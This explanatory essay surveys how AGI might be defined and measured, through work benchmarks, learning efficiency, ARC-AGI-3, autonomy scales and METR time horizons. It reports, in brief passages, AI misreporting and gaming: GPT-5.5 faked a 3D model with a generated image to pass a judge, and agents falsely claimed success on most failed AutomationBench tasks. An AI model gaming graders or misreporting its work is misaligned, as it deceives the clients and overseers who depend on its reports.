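Manus, the best agent in the first round, completed six projects, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Those six were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. Grok 4 ranked above GPT-5 by projects completed, with five to GPT-5's four, but below it by their value, with $858 to GPT-5's $1,180. With so few successes, the difference could be luck, but it shows that counting by projects and counting by pay can give different results for real work as well as in an invented economy.

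Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent. Fable 5 led the July 2026 ranking in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with Claude Opus 4.8 second at 8.3 per cent. That ranking predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's projects as examples, but judged that a client would reject all of them.

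Part of the rise may come from better test conditions. The first agents had a budget of up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150 and up to 24 hours. A second AI agent also criticised each draft, and Fable 5 could revise until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing. Clients had paid human freelancers a median of $200 and an average of $633 per project. Fable 5 presumably spent less than its full budget, but the automation rate alone doesn't show whether it was cheaper than a freelancer.

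Mazeika and colleagues have a separate measure for price, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the cost of the fixed bundle of projects falls when a buyer uses AI wherever it does an acceptable job for less:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) ÷ Σ H

Here H is the human price of a project and A is the cost of the cheapest AI version, which counts as infinite if every agent fails. Projects are weighted by their human price, so a project keeps its weight after AI has made it cheap. But the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of the time a buyer spends finding out that they failed. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, those costs could easily exceed the savings.

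### Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench

Human grading is slow and expensive, and two benchmarks from 2026 rely mainly on software instead. One of them, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), has 1,490 tasks across 55 fields, all based on projects that had taken professionals days or weeks. About nine in ten of the tasks are private. An agent works on a virtual computer, and code usually checks its output against a hidden reference. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to score at all. For example, a plan for machining a part scores zero if the cutting tool would hit something, however accurate the rest of the plan is.

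In June 2026 the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24 per cent of the public tasks and none of the hardest group. By November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9 per cent, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. With partial credit, Gemini scored 77.4 per cent. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but a client can't do much with a partly correct circuit board.

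The public set of tasks also shrank from 152 to 122 between June and November. Astra scored 34.2 per cent in an earlier ranking by Snorkel AI and 42.6 per cent in the new one, but it may have passed 52 tasks both times, since 52 is 34.2 per cent of 152 and 42.6 per cent of 122. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure for Astra as 59.3 per cent. Whether Astra completes "most" of this exam therefore depends on whose figure one uses.

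*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on office work that runs across several programs. It comes from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. In one task, two meetings clash, and the agent has to look up which has priority under company policy, mark the other as rescheduled and tell colleagues. The benchmark gives no partial credit, because businesses don't want half-finished workflows. The agent passes only if all the required records are correct at the end, and it fails if it emails the whole company to be sure of reaching the right person.

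Claude Opus 4.7 had the best first score, 9.9 per cent, in April 2026. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported 41.4 per cent for Astra in September.

These scores probably understate how much routine office work AI can do, because Zapier deliberately made the tasks hard. Shepard and Salimans started with workflows that were difficult to set up, then added irrelevant data, misleadingly similar names and policies that override one another. Anthropic's small Haiku model scored 97 per cent on a separate set of simple workflows, while Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5 per cent on the benchmark. If four-fifths of a firm's workflows were simple, and an agent completed 97 per cent of those and 41 per cent of the rest, it would complete 86 per cent overall.

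AutomationBench is also relevant to whether the charter's plural "systems" allows several models to share the work. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal scores, but Gemini failed 71 per cent of the tasks that Opus solved. Together they solved about 16.6 per cent of the tasks, two-thirds more than Opus alone. To benefit, a firm would have to know which model to trust with each task. It couldn't rely on the models' own reports, because Opus reported success in 72 per cent of its failures and Gemini in 91 per cent.

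### Why the scores disagree

GPT-5's work was good enough on 39 per cent of GDPval tasks but only 1.7 per cent of Remote Labor Index projects. Differences in how the two benchmarks are designed can explain much of this gap.

| Test | Unit of work | What counts as success | Grader | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One work product | At least as good as an expert's | Experts in the occupation | 47.6% (October 2025) |
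| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | A reasonable client would accept it | Trained evaluators | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | A professional workflow | Full marks on every check | Mostly code | 24.0% (June 2026), 45.9% (November 2026) |
| AutomationBench | An office workflow across several programs | Every record correct at the end | Code | 9.9% (April 2026), 41.4% (September 2026) |

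An agent has more chances to fail on a larger unit of work. If a project had four parts and an agent had an independent 39 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole project only 2.3 per cent of the time. Real projects aren't that simple, and the two tests also cover different work. GDPval consists largely of office documents, while the Remote Labor Index has many design, animation and audio projects. But whole jobs will generally be harder than the tasks within them, because one bad part can ruin the result.

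An AI's score also depends on how much information it is given. GDPval's requests include everything the AI needs, so it doesn't have to find out what the client wants or where the figures are. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, and GPT-5 did worse. On AutomationBench, finding the information is a large part of the test. When Zapier supplied hints about where to look, even small models scored roughly 80 to 100 per cent. A new employee would usually get hints like these from colleagues, so it isn't obvious whether testing with or without hints is the fairer comparison with a person.

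None of the four tests includes a client who looks at a draft and asks for changes. This can count against AI, since a freelancer who sends the wrong file would normally get a chance to replace it. It can also make AI look better than it is, because many jobs involve answering a confused or changeable client, and the tests leave that out. Even without a client, self-checking can affect the results. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points by telling it to inspect its own files and making some changes to its tools.

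Graders can disagree about the same piece of work. Two GDPval experts agreed 71 per cent of the time. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94 per cent of the time, probably because most of the projects they saw were clear failures. Automated judges can be much too generous. The Center for AI Safety tuned one to match human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model.

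Grading with code avoids this generosity, but it limits the test to tasks whose results code can check. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game", because code can't check whether the result is good, and accept "reproduce this existing game". Much well-paid work consists of deciding what would be good, so a test that leaves out those decisions can overstate how much of a designer's or manager's job AI can do.

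### What a score above 50 per cent would show

A GDPval score above 50 per cent would show that experts usually consider the AI's finished work at least as good as a professional's when the request is clear and complete, but not which half of the work a firm could hand over. A system might do perfect work in 22 occupations and useless work in the other 22, or succeed half the time in all 44. Firms could stop checking the first system's work in half the occupations. They would have to check everything the second system produced, and would save about 26 per cent by OpenAI's cost formula.

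The same score on the Remote Labor Index would be stronger evidence that a system could replace freelancers, because it would mean that clients would accept half of the projects as delivered. Those projects could still account for a small share of the total pay. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so the cheaper half cost at most $24,000 in total. A system that completed only those would have an automation rate of 50 per cent but earn at most about a sixth of the pay, while one that completed only the more expensive half would have the same rate and earn at least five-sixths.

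On Agents' Last Exam, a pass rate above 50 per cent would show breadth, since the tasks come from 55 fields, but it couldn't be converted into a share of jobs or wages. Sun and colleagues deliberately didn't choose industries by economic rank. The November version has 26 tasks in the physical and life sciences and two in education and information, though far more people teach than work as scientists. Passing half of AutomationBench would mean an agent could handle many of the office workflows that businesses find hard to automate. It would probably already handle most of the easy ones, so its share of all office workflows would be well above 50 per cent.

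Averaging the four scores would not show whether a system meets the charter's "most" either, because the tests count different things and all leave out physical work. The Remote Labor Index also excludes tutoring and other work with clients, and GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between people. In the economy of 100 workers, a system could get full marks on all four tests and still do none of the 60 carers' work, except perhaps their paperwork.

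*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that economic definitions can't settle whether current AI qualifies without evidence that it has replaced labour. That is too strict for OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by what it can do, but a claim to have met the charter's definition does need to specify which tasks it covers. A usable version might require one system to do better work than the median worker, at no greater cost including checking, on tasks that accounted for more than half of American wages in 2024. Testing that would mean sampling every large occupation, including carers, and weighting each result by pay.

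## Learning speed: whether skill without quick learning is enough

A test weighted by pay would measure what a system can do when it is tested. It would not directly measure learning efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. Two bookkeeping programs could earn the same score even if one had needed a thousand times as much practice as the other.

OpenAI's charter doesn't mention learning speed, so a system that outperforms people at most paid work meets its definition even if it needed millions of examples for each job and will never learn another. Writers on transformative AI don't require quick learning either, since an AI that cured enough diseases would change the economy however slowly it had learned medicine.

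Morris and colleagues include learning among their metacognitive tasks because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every use, but they don't say how fast a system must learn. If a clerk learns a new procedure in an afternoon and a system needs a month of retraining, the system's rating depends on whether the tester counts the month. Burnell and colleagues' proposed 2026 framework comes closer to setting a speed, because people and machines would take each test with the same instructions and examples.

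### From learning to efficient learning

Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* (2015) defines an AGI as a machine that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can, even if it hasn't mastered them yet. A school-leaver can't audit a company but could learn to, and a machine with the same potential in every field would meet Shanahan's definition but not the charter's. His definition would exclude a machine that had every skill of today's workforce but couldn't learn a new one, although that machine would meet the charter's definition.

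Shanahan's wording sets no speed either, so a machine that needed 10,000 years of practice to learn bookkeeping would still qualify. The AI researcher François Chollet addressed this omission in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. A developer who can add unlimited amounts of both can produce any level of skill, so that skill is weak evidence of how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Krakauer cites a compatible conclusion by Ilić and Gignac, based on 12 benchmarks, that "achievement" describes language models' scores better than "intelligence" does.

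In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of firms that sell AI companies practice environments, where AI models learn skills such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. He thought this approach made little sense if the companies were close to a system that learned as people do.

Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* uses the mathematics of information, but *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a plain version: the speed of acquiring a skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it. A simple form is

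learning efficiency = S ÷ (P + E)

where S is the skill gained, P is what the system brought to the task (knowledge and built-in structure) and E is its experience of the task itself. Chollet's full measure covers a range of tasks and also takes account of how far each one differs from what the system has met before.

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. Its *ARC-AGI Series* calls the automation of most economically valuable work "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". Someone planning for unemployment could accept both claims and still use the economic definition.

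Efficient learning may not be all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts such learning as one manifestation of intelligence. For example, an elderly judge may be slow to learn new software and still reason about a case better than any of their colleagues.

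### Two systems and a tax form

Suppose two systems know nothing about tax, and both learn to fill in a tax form correctly 95 per cent of the time. The slow learner needs 10,000 worked examples and the quick learner needs 20. With P at zero, the slow learner gains 95 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0095 percentage points per example. The quick learner gains 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75 points per example, which is 500 times as much.

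The comparison changes if the quick learner's developer had already trained it on 30,000 similar forms from other countries. Those forms belong in P, so its efficiency falls to 95 ÷ 30,020, or about 0.003 points per example, a third of the slow learner's. Nobody can tell which system learns better without knowing about each one's earlier training.

Suppose the tax authority now replaces the form, and both systems have to start again. Assume also that the quick learner had no hidden training after all. At an accountancy firm that files 50 of these forms a week, the quick learner is back to 95 per cent within the first week, while the slow learner needs 200 weeks, or almost four years. If the form changes every year, the slow learner never catches up.

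| Test | Slow learner | Quick learner | Does the test show the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old form | 95% correct | 95% correct | No |
| The new form after 20 examples | Far below 95% | 95% correct | Yes |
| A year's work at the firm (2,600 new forms) | Never reaches 95% | At 95% after the first 20 forms | Yes |
| The new form after the developer supplies 10,000 examples | 95% correct | 95% correct | No |

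The last row shows the economic case for ignoring learning speed. As soon as the tax authority published the new form, a developer could generate 10,000 examples, retrain the slow learner overnight and send it back to the firm, so the firm would have no reason to complain. This is practical for a form that millions of people use, but not for a grant form that one charity fills in 40 times a year. The charity would take 250 years to produce 10,000 real examples, and an outside developer may not know how the charity's trustees like the answers worded.

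A fixed basket of tasks favours systems that learn slowly, because developers know in advance what kinds of work it contains. The four work benchmarks in the previous section also provide little evidence about whether a system improves with practice. None of them gives a system 20 jobs from the same client and checks whether the twentieth is done better than the first.

### Patel's case for learning on the job

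Patel made an economic argument about learning in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated their work about five out of ten. His main complaint was that they didn't get better. A human editor improves over months by taking in feedback and noticing small mistakes, but Patel could only rewrite a model's instructions.

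He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing detailed notes for the next student. No one would learn to play that way, however good the notes became.

Patel granted that models learn something within a session. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and explained what was wrong, the model's next suggestions could be good, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Some coding tools summarised long sessions to preserve this learning. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary had left out the reason for it.

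Patel therefore rejected the idea that large firms were slow to use AI because their managers were stodgy. Altman would give a similar explanation in 2026. The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken had told Patel that white-collar tasks should be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped, but Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear in that case.

Patel's forecasts show that he didn't think all valuable work required such learning. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, a week-long assignment that includes chasing missing invoices. He gave the same odds that AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, but not until 2032.

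Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that learning on the job often wasn't what held AI back. He said models were failing at software engineering tasks that take a person three hours, mostly because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. He also thought developers could make up for inefficient learning with far more data, because a company can train a model once and use it in many places.

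In the tax example, if 1,000 human bookkeepers each need 20 practice forms, they use 20,000 in total, twice as many as the slow learner needs for all its copies. A slow learner can therefore need less practice overall to acquire knowledge that every workplace shares. Slow learning is much less suitable for knowledge specific to one workplace, such as which supplier tends to bill twice, because all that practice benefits only one employer.

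In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI had advanced very quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and he argued that much of AI research has the same advantage because a company can measure whether a new method trains a better model.

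Eleven days later, Patel (2026) maintained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that missing learning abilities still limited the models' productivity. He said GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But he now expected a remedy sooner, because he thought AI systems good at AI research would quickly produce successors as generally capable as people. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had made much the same argument to him in 2025, predicting that automated research would bring on-the-job learning forward to about 2028.

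### If the job needs learning, test the whole job

Defenders of a work-based definition can accept nearly everything Patel says about video editing without adding a separate condition about learning speed. If a job requires learning, a system that can't learn will do it badly, and a test of the whole job will show that. If the system does the job well without learning, its employer has lost nothing.

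This is a good defense of the charter, but it makes the charter much harder to test. Patel's standard was that after six months an editor should deeply understand his preferences and what works for his audience. Testing a system against that standard would take about six months with the same employer. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are long for a benchmark, but on average they took professionals less time than a new employee's first week.

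The charter also requires AGI to outperform people at only "most" work. A system could fail at every job that depends on learning and still qualify, provided those jobs made up less than half of the total. Whether Patel or the charter's defenders are right therefore depends largely on how much paid work requires knowledge that a worker can get only by doing that particular job. Patel's estimate of what would happen if AI progress halted implies that this share is large in white-collar work, but nobody in the exchange had measured it.

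Chollet's measure has one advantage over even a perfect test of today's jobs, because it bears on work that doesn't exist yet. A system trained separately for each current occupation could be unable to do a new one. Burnell and colleagues regard the two kinds of test as complementary, because tests of faculties such as learning help explain why a system fails, while tests on real work help predict its economic effects.

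### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Chollet published a set of puzzles with his 2019 paper to measure learning efficiency, and ARC Prize has run competitions based on such puzzles since 2024. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The foundation came to suspect that developers, deliberately or not, had trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the models could score well without learning efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third benchmark, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3, which used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning although the testers had mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test.

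ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the aim, so the player has to work out by experiment how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. They kept 110 of the 135 games private.

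Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. This is the sense in which humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, so people who gave up don't count. The score for a level is

score = (h ÷ a)²

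where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took, with a cap on the credit for beating people. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, and levels the system doesn't complete score zero.

The number of actions stands for E in Chollet's formula, the experience of the task. Thinking between moves doesn't count against the score. The score has no term for P, which the foundation tries to keep small by making the games unfamiliar. Outsiders can't easily check how many similar games a developer used in training, so an excellent score could partly reflect hidden practice, like the quick learner's 30,000 foreign tax forms.

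Scores on the semi-private games, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test commercial models, rose very quickly in 2026. The spring figure comes from its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| When (2026) | Model | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
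| September | GPT-6 Astra | Keeps reasoning between requests | 99.9% |

The last two scores differ because of what Astra could remember. With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other version also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the standard software allows an equal comparison between companies and that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The higher score is the better guide to how quickly Astra learns in use, since OpenAI sells the memory features with the model and human testers did not have to forget their reasoning after every move.

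The results also went against the foundation's guess, made before it launched the benchmark, that AI systems would still need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. In a run that scored 98.6 per cent (not the one that scored 99.9), Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

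The 99.9 per cent run was efficient in actions but expensive. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers earned roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's measure doesn't account for this difference in cost, which would matter to an employer.

OpenAI had launched Astra as the start of an "AGI era", but ARC Prize called the score a major milestone and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, which is true of very little other work. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had warned in June that definitions like Chollet's could end up measuring aptitude for one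 class of puzzle.

The foundation's caution is reasonable, but the result still matters. Sceptics had a specific reason to think that models couldn't learn an unfamiliar task from little experience, but on these games Astra did so better than most people. As late as 24 November, Patel still named quick mastery of unfamiliar video games as a key difference between people and current AI. That may be true of long commercial games, but it is no longer true of the games in ARC-AGI-3.

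### Notes, summaries and code

Much of the 2026 research on learning during use leaves the model unchanged and improves what it can write down and consult. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the standard test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move and eventually its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on those games.

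Other researchers let agents store what they learn as programs. *Schema* (2026) describes agents that explore an unknown environment and write code to model it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) examines which parts of that approach a coding agent needs. ARC Prize saw Astra do something similar when it could run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

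Software built around a model can also hide how little the model has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an early trial in which a research team's software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at zero on another. Human designers had supplied much of the strategy for the first game, and that strategy didn't transfer to the second. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that an NVIDIA system scored 100 per cent on the public games in August, but ARC Prize doesn't accept public scores as evidence of progress towards AGI, because designers can study those games beforehand.

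Written memory has worked better than Patel's experience in 2025 suggested, at least for games whose rules fit into a page of notes. But successful human attempts at these games took about eight minutes, while a job lasts for years. Much of what a new bookkeeper learns could go into notes, such as which client sends receipts late and which wants every query by telephone. An editor's sense of what an audience will find funny is harder to write down, so a system that learns through notes may become a good bookkeeper well before it becomes a good editor. An employer could test this by giving a system and a new recruit the same kind of work for six months and comparing how much each improved between the first month and the last.

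## Autonomy: part of the definition or a choice about use

Autonomy is the extent to which a system works without human direction or checking. Definitions of AGI differ on whether it matters. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a system that people have to direct and check throughout doesn't qualify, however good its work is.

Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition. In their view, greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow, so a company could build an AGI and use it only as a tool. They compare this with driving. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, learners, driving examiners and people who enjoy driving will have reason to switch the system off, which doesn't make the car any less capable.

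### DeepMind's six levels

Morris and colleagues describe six ways of dividing work between a person and an AI system, along with the ability each is likely to need and the risks it brings.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Ability it is likely to need | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching on paper, typing in a text editor | None | Those that exist already |
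| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Grammar checker, app that translates signs | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents, generating code | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and agree on goals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
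| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI | Mass job loss, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants (not yet possible, according to the paper) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment (AI pursuing aims people did not intend), concentration of power |

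The ability levels in the table are forecasts of when each arrangement will work well. A firm could let a weak system act on its own much earlier and accept its mistakes. Some arrangements may also succeed sooner than the table suggests. Morris and colleagues, for example, think collaboration is possible with an Emerging AGI, because a general system's abilities are uneven and people can use it for the tasks it does best.

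Autonomy levels 3 to 5 may work only if the system is also good at metacognitive tasks. Even a level 5 agent, which works without continuous oversight, should recognise when to consult a person.

In the table, Morris and colleagues expect full autonomy to become workable at Exceptional AGI, the level they match to the charter. If they are right, a system that meets the rest of the charter's definition could probably work alone too, which brings the two definitions closer together.

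### Autonomy and reach

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four properties of an AI agent, and they adapt their scale of autonomy from the one for self-driving cars. The other properties are the complexity of the goals the agent can pursue, its generality, and its efficacy, which is how much it can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people.

| Grade | What the agent does alone | Their examples |
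|---|---|---|
| A.0: None | Nothing, since it acts only as a person dictates | None |
| A.1: Restricted | One automated task | None |
| A.2: Partial | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over at any time | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| A.3: Intermediate | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | AlphaGo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| A.4: High | Everything in certain circumstances | Waymo's self-driving car |
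| A.5: Full | Everything, without oversight | None |

Waymo's car is more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but does far fewer kinds of task, so autonomy is a poor guide to general intelligence. It is also a poor guide to danger, because AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy grade even though AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go and Claude can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore rate AlphaGo's efficacy at 1 out of 5 and Claude's at 3. They draw the same distinction in finance between a program that recommends trades and one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

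"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" recommends more supervision for more autonomous agents, from periodic reviews for an A.1 agent to continuous monitoring, with a way to override it, for an A.4 agent. The paper doesn't consider full autonomy a desirable goal, because the people responsible would lose control, but it makes an exception for a system with contained effects, reliable alignment and significantly limited capabilities. An AGI could hardly meet the last condition. That doesn't rule out the AGI described in OpenAI's charter, since "highly autonomous" could mean A.4, which is short of full autonomy.

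Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without outside control, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe it similarly in *Defining AI Agents*. Morris and colleagues instead use the word for an arrangement between a person and a machine. A capable system whose owner tightly restricts it has a lot of autonomy by the first definition and very little by the second. Much of the disagreement about autonomy comes from using one word for both the ability to work alone and permission to do so.

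### A system that needs an accountant

Suppose a system prepares company accounts while an accountant checks every step and corrects one in twenty. Together they produce better accounts than 90 per cent of accountants do. The system fails the charter's condition, because it can't do the job without her.

A system's rating on DeepMind's performance grid depends on the size of the tasks in the test. If each task is a single step, such as classifying a payment, a system that is right 95 per cent of the time might rank among the top tenth of accountants. The same system will usually fail if each task is to prepare a full set of accounts alone. Morris and colleagues don't specify how long the tasks should be. Long tasks would bring autonomy back into their definition, because a system can't pass them unless it can work alone.

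The charter's definition is hard to apply to a system that could prepare the accounts alone but whose owner insists on approving every step. If "highly autonomous" describes how people use a system, this one would become an AGI when its owner stopped requiring approval. OpenAI's policy of keeping AI under human control could then prevent any of its systems from counting as AGI.

The charter is better read as requiring that a system be able to work alone, whether or not anyone allows it to. On that reading, the charter and Morris and colleagues both define AGI by ability rather than use, and they differ only on whether the definition must include the ability to work alone.

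A definition based on work probably needs to include autonomy. An accountant with a spreadsheet outperforms one without, but that doesn't mean the spreadsheet outperforms accountants. If a person has to catch a system's mistakes, that person deserves part of the credit for the result. Autonomy is less necessary in a scale of intelligence, where a system's skill at each step is worth recording even if it can't yet finish the job.

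### Job loss and loss of oversight

To predict job losses, a government needs to know how much human time each piece of work still takes. Suppose a firm with ten bookkeepers buys a system that does their work but needs people to check it. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work by hand, two people can now do the work of ten. Unless the firm has extra work for the other eight, their jobs disappear, even though the system doesn't meet the charter's autonomy condition. Making it fully autonomous would eliminate only the remaining two jobs.

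The DeepMind table fits this example, since it lists mass job loss at level 4, where a person still guides the work. A labour ministry that waited for highly autonomous systems before acting could miss most of the losses. Lower prices might increase demand for bookkeeping and save some of the eight jobs, but that would depend on the market rather than on the system's autonomy.

Human oversight depends mainly on what a system may do before anyone checks its work. A mediocre program with authority to pay suppliers is under less control than a highly capable one that only drafts payments for approval. Permissions can change quickly, so testing the model alone can't show how closely it is overseen.

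Ability still affects oversight. Morris and colleagues warn that a system able to outperform its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal. Checking can also become a formality. A clerk who has to approve 600 payments in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of AI agents misunderstood when they had to take over.

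### Why task scores don't show autonomy

A system can be very good at each step of a job and still be unable to finish it. If a job has *n* steps, each depending on the one before, and the system gets each step right with probability *r*, then

chance of finishing correctly = *r*ⁿ

provided that mistakes are independent and nobody repairs them.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
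|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right would score only slightly higher on a benchmark of single steps than one that gets 95 per cent right, but it would complete a 50-step job almost eight times as often. To complete nine in ten such jobs, a system would need to get about 99.8 per cent of steps right.

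People make mistakes too, and they manage long jobs partly because they notice and repair them. If a system catches and repairs a share *c* of its own mistakes, its reliability per step rises to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and corrects four in five of its mistakes reaches 99 per cent accuracy, which raises its chance of finishing the 50 steps from 8 to 61 per cent. Checking its own work can therefore make an error-prone system as reliable as a more accurate one that doesn't check. The accounts would be just as accurate if an accountant caught the same mistakes, but the system wouldn't be working autonomously.

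AI models were still poor at checking their own work in spring 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly reported success on most of the AutomationBench tasks they failed.

Real failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, whereas the formula treats them as random. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks GPT-5 always completes could safely let it do them unsupervised. Retrying the tasks it always fails would be pointless.

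### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how long a job AI can complete. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds at a given rate, usually 50 per cent. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and takes an average of the successful times. It then runs each agent several times on the same tasks and fits a curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula as

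ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted for each AI. At a 50 per cent chance the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

A horizon of 40 hours measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

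METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

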